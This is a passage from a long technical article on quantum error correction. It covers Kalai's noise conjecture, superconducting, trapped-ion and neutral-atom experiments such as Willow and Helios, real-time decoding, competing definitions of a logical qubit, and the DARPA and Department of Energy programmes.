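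Error correction would fail if every pair of qubits in a large code behaved like this. Kalai analyzes a simple model in which noise hits at least one qubit of any given pair with probability t, and hits both in a third of those cases. He proves that at least a quarter of all the qubits then fail in the same round with a probability of about 0.22t or more. With t at 0.5%, this happens about once in 900 rounds, and no code can repair it. Kalai arrived at the conjecture by asking what kind of noise would defeat error correction. He says he never saw it as a reason for people to change their minds, and he meant it as a test for quantum computers to pass.

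They may be passing it. If t were one in a thousand, roughly the error rate of today's best two-qubit gates, then under Kalai's model a quarter of the qubits would fail together about once in 4,500 rounds. The distance-7 memory on Helios lost its logical qubit about once in 200,000 rounds. The comparison is rough, because such an event might not always corrupt the logical qubit, and Kalai does not fix the size of t. Lavasani and colleagues also found that syndromes correlate only with others in the same or adjacent rounds. This counts against errors that persist over time, but Kalai's conjecture is about qubits that fail together within a round, and the team did not measure such failures directly.

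Kalai's second argument, which he began with Guy Kindler around 2013, does not assume unusual noise. It concerns machines without full error correction, known as noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) machines. If the noise per operation stays fixed while the number of qubits grows, the output loses its fine structure and an ordinary computer can imitate it. Kalai (2019) therefore predicted in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* that near-term experiments would achieve neither quantum supremacy, meaning a task beyond any ordinary computer, nor good-quality error-correcting codes. Google announced quantum supremacy that October. Kalai (2020) wrote in *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* that this "seems to refute my argument". But he did not give up the argument, and he examined Google's data with Yosi Rinott and other colleagues. In September 2026 he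 still saw no conclusive evidence that anyone could do even a much easier, 20-qubit version of Google's task without help from classical computation.

The mathematical half of this argument has held up well. Dorit Aharonov and colleagues later found an efficient classical method for sampling from a broad class of random quantum circuits with constant noise. Applying the argument to actual machines is harder, as Kalai (2022) acknowledges in *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will*, under the heading "The Weak Link in My Argument". The theorem describes what happens as the number of qubits grows without limit at a fixed noise level, but an actual machine has a finite size, and its engineers keep lowering the noise. If they get below the threshold at a size where the theorem does not yet apply, error correction can suppress errors from then on. A Λ well above 1, on two quite different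 kinds of hardware, is hard to reconcile with his prediction about codes, unless "good-quality" means better than distance 7.

Kalai calls his noise conjecture open and has described how to settle part of it. An experimenter would treat the three-qubit construction as a single gate, feed it sixteen different inputs, and work out from the outputs how often noise scrambles both end qubits together. Machines that IBM already offers over the internet could run a first version. A critic told him that few laboratories would bother because they think the conjecture very unlikely, and he concedes that this is fair. Larger codes will test the conjecture even if nobody runs this experiment. Kalai's example of a state that he believes nobody can make is a surface code of distance 15 with noise low and independent enough for fault tolerance, which would take 449 physical qubits by the formula above.

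## How did the hardware get from two qubits to error-corrected memory?

While theorists were working out error correction in 1995 and 1996, the leading quantum processor was a single ion. Early in 1995 Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller had proposed holding a row of ions in an electric trap and using their shared vibration to pass information between them. Monroe and Wineland's group at NIST tested the key step that year on one beryllium ion. One qubit was the ion's motion, either at rest or vibrating with one quantum of energy, and the other was a pair of the ion's internal states. Laser pulses flipped the internal state only if the ion was vibrating, which made the sequence a controlled NOT. Also in 1995, Jeff Kimble's group at Caltech made photons shift each other's phase using a single caesium atom. Neither apparatus could run a program of any significant length.

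### Seven qubits in a tube of liquid

For several years after that, the largest quantum computers were tubes of liquid. They used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the effect behind hospital MRI scanners. In a strong magnet, certain atomic nuclei point either with the field or against it, and radio pulses switch them between the two states. Nuclei in the same molecule slightly shift each other's frequencies, so a pulse can flip one nucleus or leave it alone depending on the state of its neighbour. In 1997 David Cory's group showed how to compute this way, and Neil Gershenfeld and Isaac Chuang did so separately. Each tube held an enormous number of identical molecules, all running the same program, and the output was their average signal.

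NMR machines ran some of the first quantum algorithms, and in 1998 Cory and colleagues used one to test a three-qubit code against phase flips. In 2001 Chuang's team at IBM ran Shor's algorithm on a molecule with seven usable nuclei to factor 15. NMR machines then ranked near the top by number of qubits, but the method had little room to grow. At room temperature the nuclei point almost at random, and each added qubit roughly halves the usable signal. In 1999 Samuel Braunstein and colleagues had shown that the states in NMR experiments up to then were so noisy that they could be described without entanglement. NMR also offered no good way to reset a qubit during a run, and error correction needs a steady supply of fresh qubits.

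### Superconducting gates reach the threshold

A superconducting qubit is a small metal circuit on a chip, kept at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Its lowest two energy levels serve as 0 and 1. A thin insulating barrier in the circuit, called a Josephson junction, makes the energy levels unevenly spaced, so a microwave pulse tuned to the gap between the lowest two has little effect on the others. In 1999 Yasunobu Nakamura's group at the Japanese company NEC saw such a circuit oscillate between its two states for about two billionths of a second. Better designs and cleaner materials have since extended qubit lifetimes more than ten-thousandfold.

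In 2014, Rami Barends and colleagues in John Martinis's group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built a row of five qubits whose one-qubit gates worked 99.92% of the time and whose best two-qubit gate worked 99.4% of the time. These error rates were at the threshold of the surface code. Google hired Martinis's group the same year.

It took another ten years to build a surface code that clearly improved as it grew. One round of correction includes several two-qubit gates on every qubit, a measurement and some waiting, all of which add errors, so a gate that performs well when measured alone is not enough. Gates run in parallel also disturb each other. A qubit can also leak into a level that is neither 0 nor 1. The code has no syndrome for leakage, and a leaked qubit keeps disrupting its gates until something resets it.

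Early experiments used codes too small to show whether larger codes would reduce errors. In 2016 a Yale group used error correction to preserve a qubit in a microwave cavity slightly longer than any uncorrected part of the apparatus could. Honeywell's quantum division, now part of Quantinuum, ran repeated correction on Steane's seven-qubit code in 2021, and a group at ETH Zurich did the same with a distance-3 surface code in 2022. In 2023 Google compared surface codes of two sizes. The error per cycle was 3.03% at distance 3 and 2.91% at distance 5, so 32 additional qubits reduced it by only 4%.

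### Circuits, ions and atoms compared

By this time, two kinds of atomic hardware were competing with superconducting circuits. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) describes Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine, whose 98 qubits are barium ions held just above a chip. Electrodes move the ions from a storage ring through a junction to eight zones where lasers act on them, so any two can be brought together. Each barium ion travels with an ytterbium ion, which lasers can cool without disturbing the qubit.

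A neutral-atom machine holds each atom in an optical tweezer, a tightly focused laser beam. To perform a gate, the tweezers bring two atoms close together and a laser excites them towards a Rydberg state, in which the outer electron moves far from the nucleus. An atom in this state shifts its neighbour's energy levels so much that the laser cannot excite both, which makes the gate conditional. One set of laser and steering signals can move and operate on a whole block of atoms at once. The table compares leading examples of the three types.

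| | Superconducting circuits | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Google's Willow | Quantinuum's Helios | Harvard and MIT's rubidium array |
| Physical qubits | 105 | 98 | up to 448 |
| Two-qubit gate error | about 0.3% | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Two-qubit gate time | tens of nanoseconds | 70 microseconds | under a microsecond |
| One round of correction | 1.1 microseconds | probably tens of milliseconds | milliseconds |
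| Which qubits can interact | neighbours on a grid | any pair | any pair |

The atomic gate error comes from a more recent experiment than the rest of that column. *High-fidelity entangling gates and nonlocal circuits with neutral atoms* (2026) reports it, along with a lower error of 0.06% for runs in which neither atom was lost.

The figure for a round on Helios is an estimate. The machine cools each batch of up to 16 ions for about two milliseconds before applying gates to it. A round of the colour code has seven layers of gates, and a layer that involves most of the ions needs about five batches. Willow finishes tens of thousands of rounds in the time Helios takes to finish one.

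The qubits also differ in how uniform they are. Atoms of one isotope are identical, but no two fabricated superconducting circuits are, so a larger code is more likely to include a bad one. In October 2026, Harper, Kolesnikow and colleagues had this problem on a 120-qubit IBM chip (*Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor*, 2026). They cut the error of a distance-5 code from 1.9% to 0.9% per round by rearranging the checks to avoid up to three poor measuring qubits, but this only about matched the best distance-3 codes on the same part of the chip. Google had made a superconducting code that improved with size two years earlier, but doing so was still not routine.

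### Willow, 2024

Google announced the Willow chip in December 2024. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) had already used it to store one logical qubit in surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. In each run they prepared a known logical state, measured the syndromes for up to 250 cycles and then read out all the data qubits. A run succeeded if the decoder, a program that infers the errors from the syndromes, recovered the prepared state. They averaged the distance-3 results over nine positions on the chip and the distance-5 results over four, so that one bad patch would not distort the comparison.

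The logical error per cycle fell by a factor of 2.14 ± 0.02 (the Λ of the previous section) with each step in distance, reaching 0.143% at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, compared with 85 for a typical physical qubit on the chip and 119 for the best one. This was the first code made of many qubits to outlive its parts, though codes in single microwave cavities had already done so.

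Several improvements since 2023 contributed, including longer-lived qubits, a neural network decoder, and the removal of leaked energy from the data qubits in every cycle. On a similar 72-qubit chip, removing the leaked energy raised Λ by 35% but reduced detected errors by only 12%, which shows that leakage does more harm than you would expect from its frequency.

At a Λ of about 2, lowering the logical error rate takes many more physical qubits. The team calculated that reaching a logical error rate of one in a million would take a distance-27 code with 1,457 physical qubits. Halving the physical error rate would make that code's logical error rate about 10,000 times lower, because the logical error rate scales with the 14th power of the physical error rate.

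### Helios, 2026

In October 2026 Lavasani and colleagues reported the colour-code experiment on Helios, which had a much larger Λ. They prepared a logical state, ran 20 rounds of syndrome measurement and checked the result:

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Logical error per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
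| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A fit to the three error rates gives a Λ of about 12, with a range of 10 to 15. The distance-7 figure is based on only three failures, so the true rate could be between 3 and 9 in a million. The error fell about 14-fold from distance 3 to 5 but less than eightfold from 5 to 7. This might mean that the gains are starting to shrink, but it could also be chance. The team's simulation predicts an error rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ at distance 7, which would produce one or two failures on average, so three is not unusual. Even a Λ of 8 would be far better than Willow's.

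The sample is small partly because the machine is slow. The distance-7 runs total 580,000 rounds, which must have taken Helios many hours. At Willow's cycle time, that many rounds would take less than a second, not counting the time between runs.

Low gate errors explain much of the result, but correcting leakage again mattered. A barium ion has six levels close to the two that form the qubit. While cooling the ions, Helios also applies laser pulses that return leaked ions to the qubit's levels. Three cycles of pulses reduce the leaked share to about 15% of its starting value. This lowered the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5, compared with only swapping data qubits for fresh ones.

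Lavasani and colleagues decoded everything after the runs had ended. This doesn't affect the validity of a memory test, because nothing in the run depends on the decoder's output, but it does matter once the machine has to compute.

### Neutral atoms, 2025 and 2026

Neutral atoms are easier to collect in large numbers than ions or circuits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) mentions an array of 6,100 trapped atoms, although nobody had computed with it. The particular weakness of neutral atoms is that they heat up and escape from their tweezers.

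Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer*, stored a logical qubit in surface codes of distance 3 and 5 for four rounds of error correction. The larger code had an error rate of 0.62% per round, 2.14 times lower than the smaller code. By coincidence, Willow showed the same factor, though with less uncertainty. About half of the physical errors were lost atoms, which the team could identify with cameras, and an error is easier to correct when its location is known. Using this information together with a neural-network decoder improved the result by a factor of 1.7.

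Four rounds are too few to show that a memory can run indefinitely. The team used a fresh block of measuring atoms for each round and read all the blocks at the end. In *Quantum error correction with the toric code*, Atom Computing and collaborators (2026) instead measured atoms during the run and replaced missing ones from a reservoir, which they refilled every ten cycles. They also swapped the roles of data and measuring atoms each cycle, so every atom was soon measured, cooled and reset. They ran the toric code, a relative of the surface code on a grid whose edges join up, for 90 cycles with 16 data atoms and 70 cycles with 32.

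The larger code did better in the short runs, by an average factor of 1.3 after four cycles. In the long runs with refilling, one type of logical error had nearly the same rate in both codes, 0.63% and 0.64% per cycle, and the other fell only from 3.4% to 3.0% with the larger code. So neutral-atom machines had improved with code size and had run for long periods, but had not yet clearly done both at once. Atom Computing also ran a simpler code that guards against only one type of flip. At distance 7, it kept its information for 225 seconds on average, while an individual atom stayed in its trap for 10 to 16 seconds.

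### Gates on encoded qubits

Computing requires operating on stored qubits as well as preserving them. On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues also ran random sequences of two-qubit Clifford operations, which are easy to perform on encoded qubits. The error per operation was 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ on unencoded ions, 7 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3 and 7 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5. They couldn't test distance 7 because it needs two blocks of 73 qubits, and Helios has only 98.

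Codes that use long-range connections can fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical qubits. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues encoded two logical qubits of distance 6 in 20 data qubits, where surface codes of the same distance would use 72 (*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, 2026). The error per logical Clifford operation was 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about a quarter of the physical error rate, and they discarded no runs.

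Superconducting chips cannot bring distant qubits together, so they use lattice surgery. The machine joins two neighbouring patches of surface code into one larger patch by measuring extra checks along the seam, then separates them again, which entangles the two logical qubits. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports a controlled NOT and two other Clifford gates made from such steps on a 107-qubit chip, without discarding runs. All the patches had distance 3, so the experiment could not show whether the gates improve as the code grows. Harper and colleagues entangled two distance-3 qubits with a fidelity (closeness to the intended state) above 93%, but kept only the 40% of runs in which preparation showed no errors.

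The largest encoded computations so far rely on error detection, which means noticing an error and throwing away the run. On Helios, Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, used "iceberg" codes, which protect any even number of logical qubits with only two extra physical ones. Two checks each cover the whole block. One tests whether the number of 1s is even, and the other does the same for signs. A single error changes the result of at least one check, but the checks don't show where the error happened, so the machine cannot repair it.

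The team encoded 94 logical qubits in 96 physical ones and prepared a state in which all 94 were entangled, with a fidelity of about 95%. Logical two-qubit gates in small blocks had errors of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, a seventh of the physical rate. The team also simulated a model of a three-dimensional magnet, using rotation gates that are not fully fault-tolerant, so some single faults in them go undetected.

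Discarding runs limits how long such a computation can last. A stronger version of the code, with 48 logical qubits in 80 physical ones, corrects some errors and discards only the runs it cannot repair. The team saw no logical errors in 10,000 runs with this version, but kept only about 62% of runs per round of correction. At that rate, fewer than one run in a hundred would get through ten rounds. Bluvstein and colleagues worked with up to 96 logical qubits on neutral atoms and also discarded runs to varying degrees. Specialists disagree about whether qubits in such codes should be called "logical" (see the next section).

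### Decoding while the machine runs

In a T gate, the result of measuring the magic state determines what the machine does next. The raw result may be wrong, so the decoder has to correct it before the computation can continue. If the machine produces syndromes faster than the decoder can process them, a backlog builds up. Each T gate then has to wait longer than the one before it, and the running time can grow exponentially.

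Real-time decoding is hardest for superconducting machines because their cycles are so short. Google's neural-network decoder needed 24 microseconds per cycle, but the chip produced new syndromes every 1.1 microseconds. For a real-time test at distance 5, the team used a faster program that split the work among many processor threads. It kept pace for a million cycles and finished 63 microseconds after the last syndrome arrived. It was less accurate than the neural network, with a logical error of 0.35% per cycle compared with 0.27% on the same data. The decoder's results did not yet control any later gates.

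On Helios, the neural networks that Lavasani and colleagues tested took about half a millisecond or less per round at distance 7, well within the time available. On December 2, 2026, Quantinuum announced that a decoder had guided a full computation. According to the company's press release, carried in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026), graphics processors decoded the syndromes at seven points in the program and determined what Helios did next. One of the two codes holds eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. In a separate test, decoding cut the error per layer of logical operations from 10.8% to 0.7%.

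Seven decisions are few compared with the millions or billions in a large algorithm. *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (2026) suggests that ordinary processors could keep up with more. Its decoder handled programs with up to 408 logical qubits and millions of operations, at the pace that a trapped-ion machine with 11,680 physical qubits would require, though nobody has built such a machine. As of August 2026, according to the paper, no one had demonstrated real-time decoding of a universal computation at scale.

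### T gates

Several laboratories have now performed small numbers of T gates on encoded qubits. *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026) describes the first distillation of logical magic states, by a neutral-atom team led by the company QuEra. The team combined five noisy magic states into one better state, using colour codes of distance 3 and 5.

Bluvstein and colleagues instead encoded their atoms in a 15-qubit code, in which acting on each physical qubit separately produces a logical T gate. The Eastin–Knill theorem implies that some other gate can't be performed this way in such a code, and here it is the Hadamard, the gate in Shor's interference example. They performed the Hadamard by teleportation, which entangles the block with a fresh one and then measures the old block, so that the logical state moves to the fresh block with the gate applied. Sequences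 of up to three T gates produced the expected rotations. They applied the corrections in software afterwards and discarded some runs.

On superconducting hardware, *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) reports rotations made with magic states at distance 3, with some runs discarded. A 2026 conference abstract, *Below Threshold Logical Quantum Computation at Quantinuum*, describes a non-Clifford gate on encoded ions that performed at least as well as the same gate on unencoded ions. The encoded gate used a distance-2 code, which can detect errors but not correct them.

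None of these experiments has demonstrated a supply of magic states that get steadily better as the code grows and have error rates low enough for a long algorithm. Lavasani and colleagues say their own design still lacks such a supply, along with real-time decoding of a complete circuit. Berthusen and colleagues plan to make magic states in a separate surface-code patch and transfer them to their compact code. They have tested the connection between the two codes but have not yet used it to transfer a magic state.

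### Scale, speed and long runs

Today's error-corrected machines have about a hundred physical qubits, or a few hundred if they use neutral atoms. Based on Willow's results, one logical qubit with an error rate of one in a trillion per round would need a surface code of distance 63, with 7,937 physical qubits. Based on Helios's results, it would need a colour code of distance 21, with 661. Both are long extrapolations, and the one for Helios depends on those three failures, but neither logical qubit would fit on the machine used to estimate its size. Useful algorithms also need many such logical qubits, and more physical qubits to make magic states.

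More qubits need more control equipment. Quantinuum has reduced the number of separate voltage signals per qubit from 9.9 on its H1 machine to 2.8 on Helios, mainly by sending the same signals to many electrodes in the storage areas. Atom Computing, which uses neutral atoms, says its needs include more laser power and several sets of tweezers that can move independently.

Slow machines also need a way to finish in a reasonable time. A billion rounds of correction would take about 18 minutes at Willow's pace, but a year and a half at 50 milliseconds per round. The difference in computing time is smaller than this, because lattice surgery at distance d traditionally takes about d rounds per operation, whereas atom and ion machines can do several logical gates per round. Bluvstein and colleagues found that about three gates per round worked best, and Lavasani and colleagues corrected after every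 seven. Rounds are tens of thousands of times slower on the slow machines, and needing fewer of them reduces that disadvantage by a factor of perhaps a hundred.

Memory tests also leave out much of what goes wrong in a working computer. *Quantum Technologies* (2026), a review of how to judge whole systems, warns that logical gates, magic-state production, the routing of qubits and decoder failures usually contribute more error than storage does. Some faults are too rare for a short test to catch. To find these, Google ran a code that corrects only one type of flip, at distances up to 29, for 20 billion cycles. On earlier chips, high-energy particles had caused a burst of errors about every ten seconds. A new junction design largely solved that problem, but the team found another kind of burst. It hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once and happened six times in five and a half hours. These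 bursts kept the error rate from falling below about one in ten billion per cycle, however large the code. A computation lasting several days would encounter about a hundred of them, and in 2024 the team did not know what caused them.

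## What counts as a logical qubit or a useful quantum computer?

The term "logical qubit" has no agreed meaning. In 2026, one team using the Helios quantum computer encoded 94 logical qubits in 96 ions with a code that only detects errors, while another used 73 ions to encode one logical qubit with a code that corrects them. Earlier measures of progress had similar problems.

### From a checklist to a count of operations

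David DiVincenzo, then at IBM, listed five requirements for a quantum computer in *The Physical Implementation of Quantum Computation* (2000): a scalable set of well-understood qubits, a way to put them all in a simple starting state, coherence that lasts much longer than a gate, a universal set of gates, and a way to measure individual qubits. Two more requirements covered sending qubits from place to place. The list helps explain why liquid NMR stalled, since nobody had a good way to prepare the starting state. A trap with two ions could meet every requirement except scalability, and judging scalability means predicting how machines that nobody has built yet would perform.

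Companies preferred to advertise the number of physical qubits, and both IBM and Atom Computing passed 1,000 in 2023. This number doesn't reflect error rates. If two-qubit gates fail 1% of the time and a 1,000-qubit machine pairs up all its qubits for a single layer of 500 gates, the chance that all 500 gates work is about 0.7%, so most of those qubits are no help in running a long program.

In 2019 Andrew Cross and colleagues at IBM defined quantum volume, a measure of a quantum computer's quality as well as its size. The test runs random programs with n qubits and n layers of gates. For each program, an ordinary computer calculates which half of the possible outputs should be more likely. A perfect machine would produce outputs in that half about 85% of the time, and one that produced pure noise would do so 50% of the time. A machine passes if more than two thirds of its outputs are in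 that half, and its quantum volume is 2ⁿ for the largest n at which it passes.

Quantum volume is expressed as a power of two, which makes the results sound impressive. Quantinuum reported a quantum volume of 8,388,608 in 2025, or 2²³, which means its machine passed the test with 23 qubits and 23 layers. A laptop can simulate a program of that size. The test works only while an ordinary computer can calculate the likely outputs, so a high quantum volume never shows that a machine can do something ordinary computers can't.

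A logical qubit breaks even when it performs a task better than the physical qubits that make it up. Whether it does depends on the task and on which physical qubit it is compared with. Willow's logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip and 3.4 times as long as a typical one. The survey *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) notes that this was a memory experiment without logical operations.

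Break-even is also much easier to reach if experimenters may discard bad runs. NVIDIA describes a materials-science calculation on Infleqtion's neutral-atom machine, Sqale, in which two logical qubits encoded in four atoms had lower error rates than unencoded qubits. The code could detect errors but not correct them, so the improvement came from discarding runs with detected errors.

"Below threshold" means that the logical error rate falls as the code grows (Λ is above 1), however slowly. In Google's 2023 experiment, Λ was about 1.04. If that trend had continued, reaching a logical error rate of one in a million would have taken more than half a million physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with the 1,457 that Google later projected from Willow.

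Announcements now often give the number of logical qubits, but this count can leave out errors, as the physical count did. *What quantum computer to buy?* (2026) cites a neutral-atom processor that ran circuits with 48 logical qubits and 228 logical two-qubit gates as among the clearest evidence that such machines are moving towards logical computing. Those 48 qubits were encoded in blocks of an error-detecting distance-2 code.

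In a talk in December 2024, Preskill suggested counting reliable operations instead. A "megaquop" machine can perform about a million quantum operations before it is likely to fail, so its logical error rate must be about one in a million per operation. This is a better measure because it combines size and quality. But a machine would also qualify if it ran a million gates on 20 logical qubits or a million Clifford gates on a thousand logical qubits, and a laptop could simulate either. A million operations may also be too few. In the keynote on Quantum Frontiers, Preskill said that current machines run thousands of two-qubit gates and that a wide range of applications would need billions or trillions.

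### Thirty logical qubits in eighty atoms

In September 2026 Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms on Sqale. The code had distance 2 and only detected errors, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*.

The four-atom code that NVIDIA describes shows why a distance-2 code cannot repair an unknown error. Written without normalization constants, its logical 00 state is |0000⟩ + |1111⟩ and its logical 01 state is |0011⟩ + |1100⟩. Every string in both states has an even number of 1s. If the first qubit of logical 00 flips, the state becomes |1000⟩ + |0111⟩, which has an odd number of 1s in each string, so the parity check fails. But if the second qubit of logical 01 flips, the result is the same state. The check detects the error but cannot distinguish whether the original state was 00 or 01, so the only safe option is to abandon the run.

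The review *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026) explains that correcting any single error on one logical qubit takes at least five physical qubits. Infleqtion has said that one reliable logical qubit takes from 10 to more than 1,000 physical qubits, but its own 30 logical qubits used fewer than three atoms each.

Infleqtion was open about the difference between detecting and correcting errors, since its roadmap lists 30 logical qubits for 2026 under the heading "Error Detection". But an earlier target for the same year was 10 logical qubits with error correction. In September 2025 the company announced 12 logical qubits that could correct for lost atoms but only detect other errors, and described itself as ahead of schedule. It was ahead on the number of qubits, but had not yet met the target's harder requirement of error correction.

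As on Helios, discarding runs is practical only for short programs. Infleqtion reports a two-qubit gate fidelity of 99.73%. If all 80 atoms take part in every layer of a program, each layer has 40 gates. About a third of runs would then have no gate error after 10 layers, one in 50,000 after 100 layers, and practically none after 1,000.

Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, warn that the number of attempts becomes prohibitive for the same reason. They do see a use for discarding within a larger computation, where it can improve resource states. A machine that rejects a bad magic state before using it on the data loses only that state and can continue the computation.

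Even when a logical qubit corrects errors, the experiment may run for only a few rounds. Bluvstein and colleagues, for example, ran four. Leaked and lost qubits have little time to accumulate in so few rounds.

Storing a logical qubit and computing with one are also separate achievements, and some of the lowest error rates measure neither. Harper and colleagues report an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ over 170 rounds on their IBM chip, but this comes from a stability experiment, in which the patch of code holds no logical qubit. The experiment tests whether repeating the code's checks makes their combined result, which is known in advance, more reliable. Lattice surgery depends on this reliability. The best distance-5 memory on the same chip had an error of 0.9% per round, tens of thousands of times higher.

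### The Microsoft and Qolab conditions

Troyer and Nayak work at Microsoft, and Martinis, who led Google's hardware group in the 2010s, is now at the start-up Qolab. They propose keeping the term "scalable logical qubit" for one that meets four conditions:

1. Repeated error correction sustains it throughout the computation.
2. It supports a universal set of fault-tolerant gates, with decoding fast enough for measurement results to determine what the program does next.
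3. It belongs to a family of codes in which the logical error rate falls predictably as the code grows.
4. There is a credible path to hundreds or thousands of such qubits that perform equally well. For N logical qubits with error rate ε, the number of physical qubits should grow no faster than N log(1/ε).

They expect the least demanding useful programs to need at least 100 logical qubits with error rates around 10⁻¹⁰. Codebreaking and large chemistry problems would need more than 1,000, with error rates of 10⁻¹⁵ or lower. By this standard, a megaquop machine's error rate is about 10,000 times too high for the least demanding useful programs.

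The table applies the conditions to four experiments from 2026.

| Experiment | 1. Repeated correction | 2. Universal gates, live decoding | 3. Errors fall with size | 4. Path to hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infleqtion's 30 logical qubits | No, detection only | No | No, distance 2 only | Not by discarding runs |
| Atom Computing's toric code | Yes, up to 90 cycles | No, memory only | Clearly only in short runs | Not tested |
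| Colour code on Helios | Yes, 20 rounds | No, Clifford gates and later decoding | Yes, Λ of about 12 | One distance-7 qubit takes 73 of 98 ions |
| Live decoding on Helios | Yes, at seven points | Yes, on a small scale | Not shown | Eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones |

None of them meets all four. In the long runs of the toric code experiment, one type of error hardly changed between the two code sizes. The table's assessment is therefore more cautious than that of another review. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) says the experiment proved that errors fall as the system grows.

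The two Helios experiments come closest. The colour code experiment showed errors falling as the code grew, but it had no live decoding. The computation that Rehman describes as universal and fault-tolerant used live decoding but did not show this improvement. In a separate test with its decoder, Quantinuum measured an error rate of 0.7% per layer, at which about half of all runs would fail within 100 layers.

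The four conditions cover speed only where decoding has to keep up. Troyer and colleagues treat speed separately, with cost, under "performance". Speed is Helios's weak point, and Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, considers it the constraint now that the machine's error rates are so low.

All three authors work for companies that build quantum hardware, so they have an interest in which results count. Experiments can test the first three conditions, but the fourth depends on what people find credible, so a company with few working qubits can argue that a path it has only planned on paper meets it.

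The limit on physical qubits is also stricter than it looks. In the surface code, the distance grows in proportion to log(1/ε), but the number of physical qubits grows with the square of the distance. Going from one error in a million to one in a trillion doubles log(1/ε), so the condition allows about twice as many qubits, but a code that performed like Willow's would go from 1,457 to 7,937. Read literally, the condition excludes the surface code, which Google and many others use, and the colour code on Helios. The exclusion may be unintended, since the paper elsewhere names the surface code as one of the original code families.

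### DARPA: value above cost

DARPA, the US defence research agency, doesn't set a number of qubits. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in mid-2024, aims to find out whether any approach can reach "utility scale" by 2033. DARPA defines this as the point where a machine's computational value exceeds its cost. Unlike every other measure in this section, this one cannot be met by a useless machine. But nobody can apply it until a machine exists, so for now the agency judges designs and prototypes, in three stages:

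| Stage | What the company and the agency do | Maximum award | Companies on October 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company describes a design with a plausible path to construction | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
| B | The company plans the research, identifies the risks and specifies prototypes to reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
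| C | A government team tests whether the company can build the machine as designed and run it as intended | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

Stage A lasts six months and Stage B a year, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered Stage C on October 7, 2026. Microsoft and PsiQuantum were already in Stage C because they had taken part in a pilot programme. The $300 million is a maximum. *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) reports that IonQ's agreement runs through 2029 and that any money beyond the initial sum depends on future budgets.

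The stages do not rank the companies. Google is in Stage A and Quantinuum is in Stage B, although both have some of the strongest error-correction results. Companies joined at different times, and Google joined only in September 2025. DARPA says it is judging each design on its merits and not picking winners.

DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. This can be true even if each company is unlikely to succeed. If each of the 15 companies in the table had an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 54%.

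Their chances are not fully independent, though. Microsoft will supply Atom Computing with error-correction codes and help with algorithms, so a flaw in those could hurt both. All 15 companies also depend on quantum computers having valuable computations to do. If there are few, or if ordinary computers can do them cheaply, a machine that works perfectly could still fail DARPA's test.

### The Department of Energy's contest

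In June 2026 the US Department of Energy announced a contest to demonstrate fault-tolerant machines in 2028, with logical qubits "numbering in the low hundreds", for work in chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics. Quantum Computing Report gave the target as 150 to 250 logical qubits. The department launched the contest in September, with up to $215 million for American firms that reach certain milestones (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). By then the target was 100 or more, according to *DOE $215M Q Competition* (Ivezic, 2026).

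Helios's 94 error-detected logical qubits are already close to 100, so the difficulty of the contest depends on how strictly the department interprets "fault-tolerant" and on what the machines have to compute. The American Institute of Physics reports that the executive order behind the contest requires scientific uses "on a path towards economically significant applications". This requirement is easier to meet than DARPA's definition, because a machine can be on such a path while costing far more than its results are worth.

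The department plans to judge the machines on eight science problems. According to Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*, the department had published no benchmarks for these problems by mid-October, so outsiders had no agreed way to tell whether a machine had solved one.

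## Has a quantum computer done anything a classical computer cannot?

In the 2010s, a quantum computer worth more than it cost was too distant to be a practical goal, so physicists set an easier one, to perform a computation, however useless, that no ordinary computer could manage. Preskill (2012), in *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier*, named this "quantum supremacy". He thought a machine might achieve it by running an algorithm with a large speed-up, such as Shor's, or sooner by simulating exotic states of matter. Most researchers now say "quantum advantage" to mean much the same thing.

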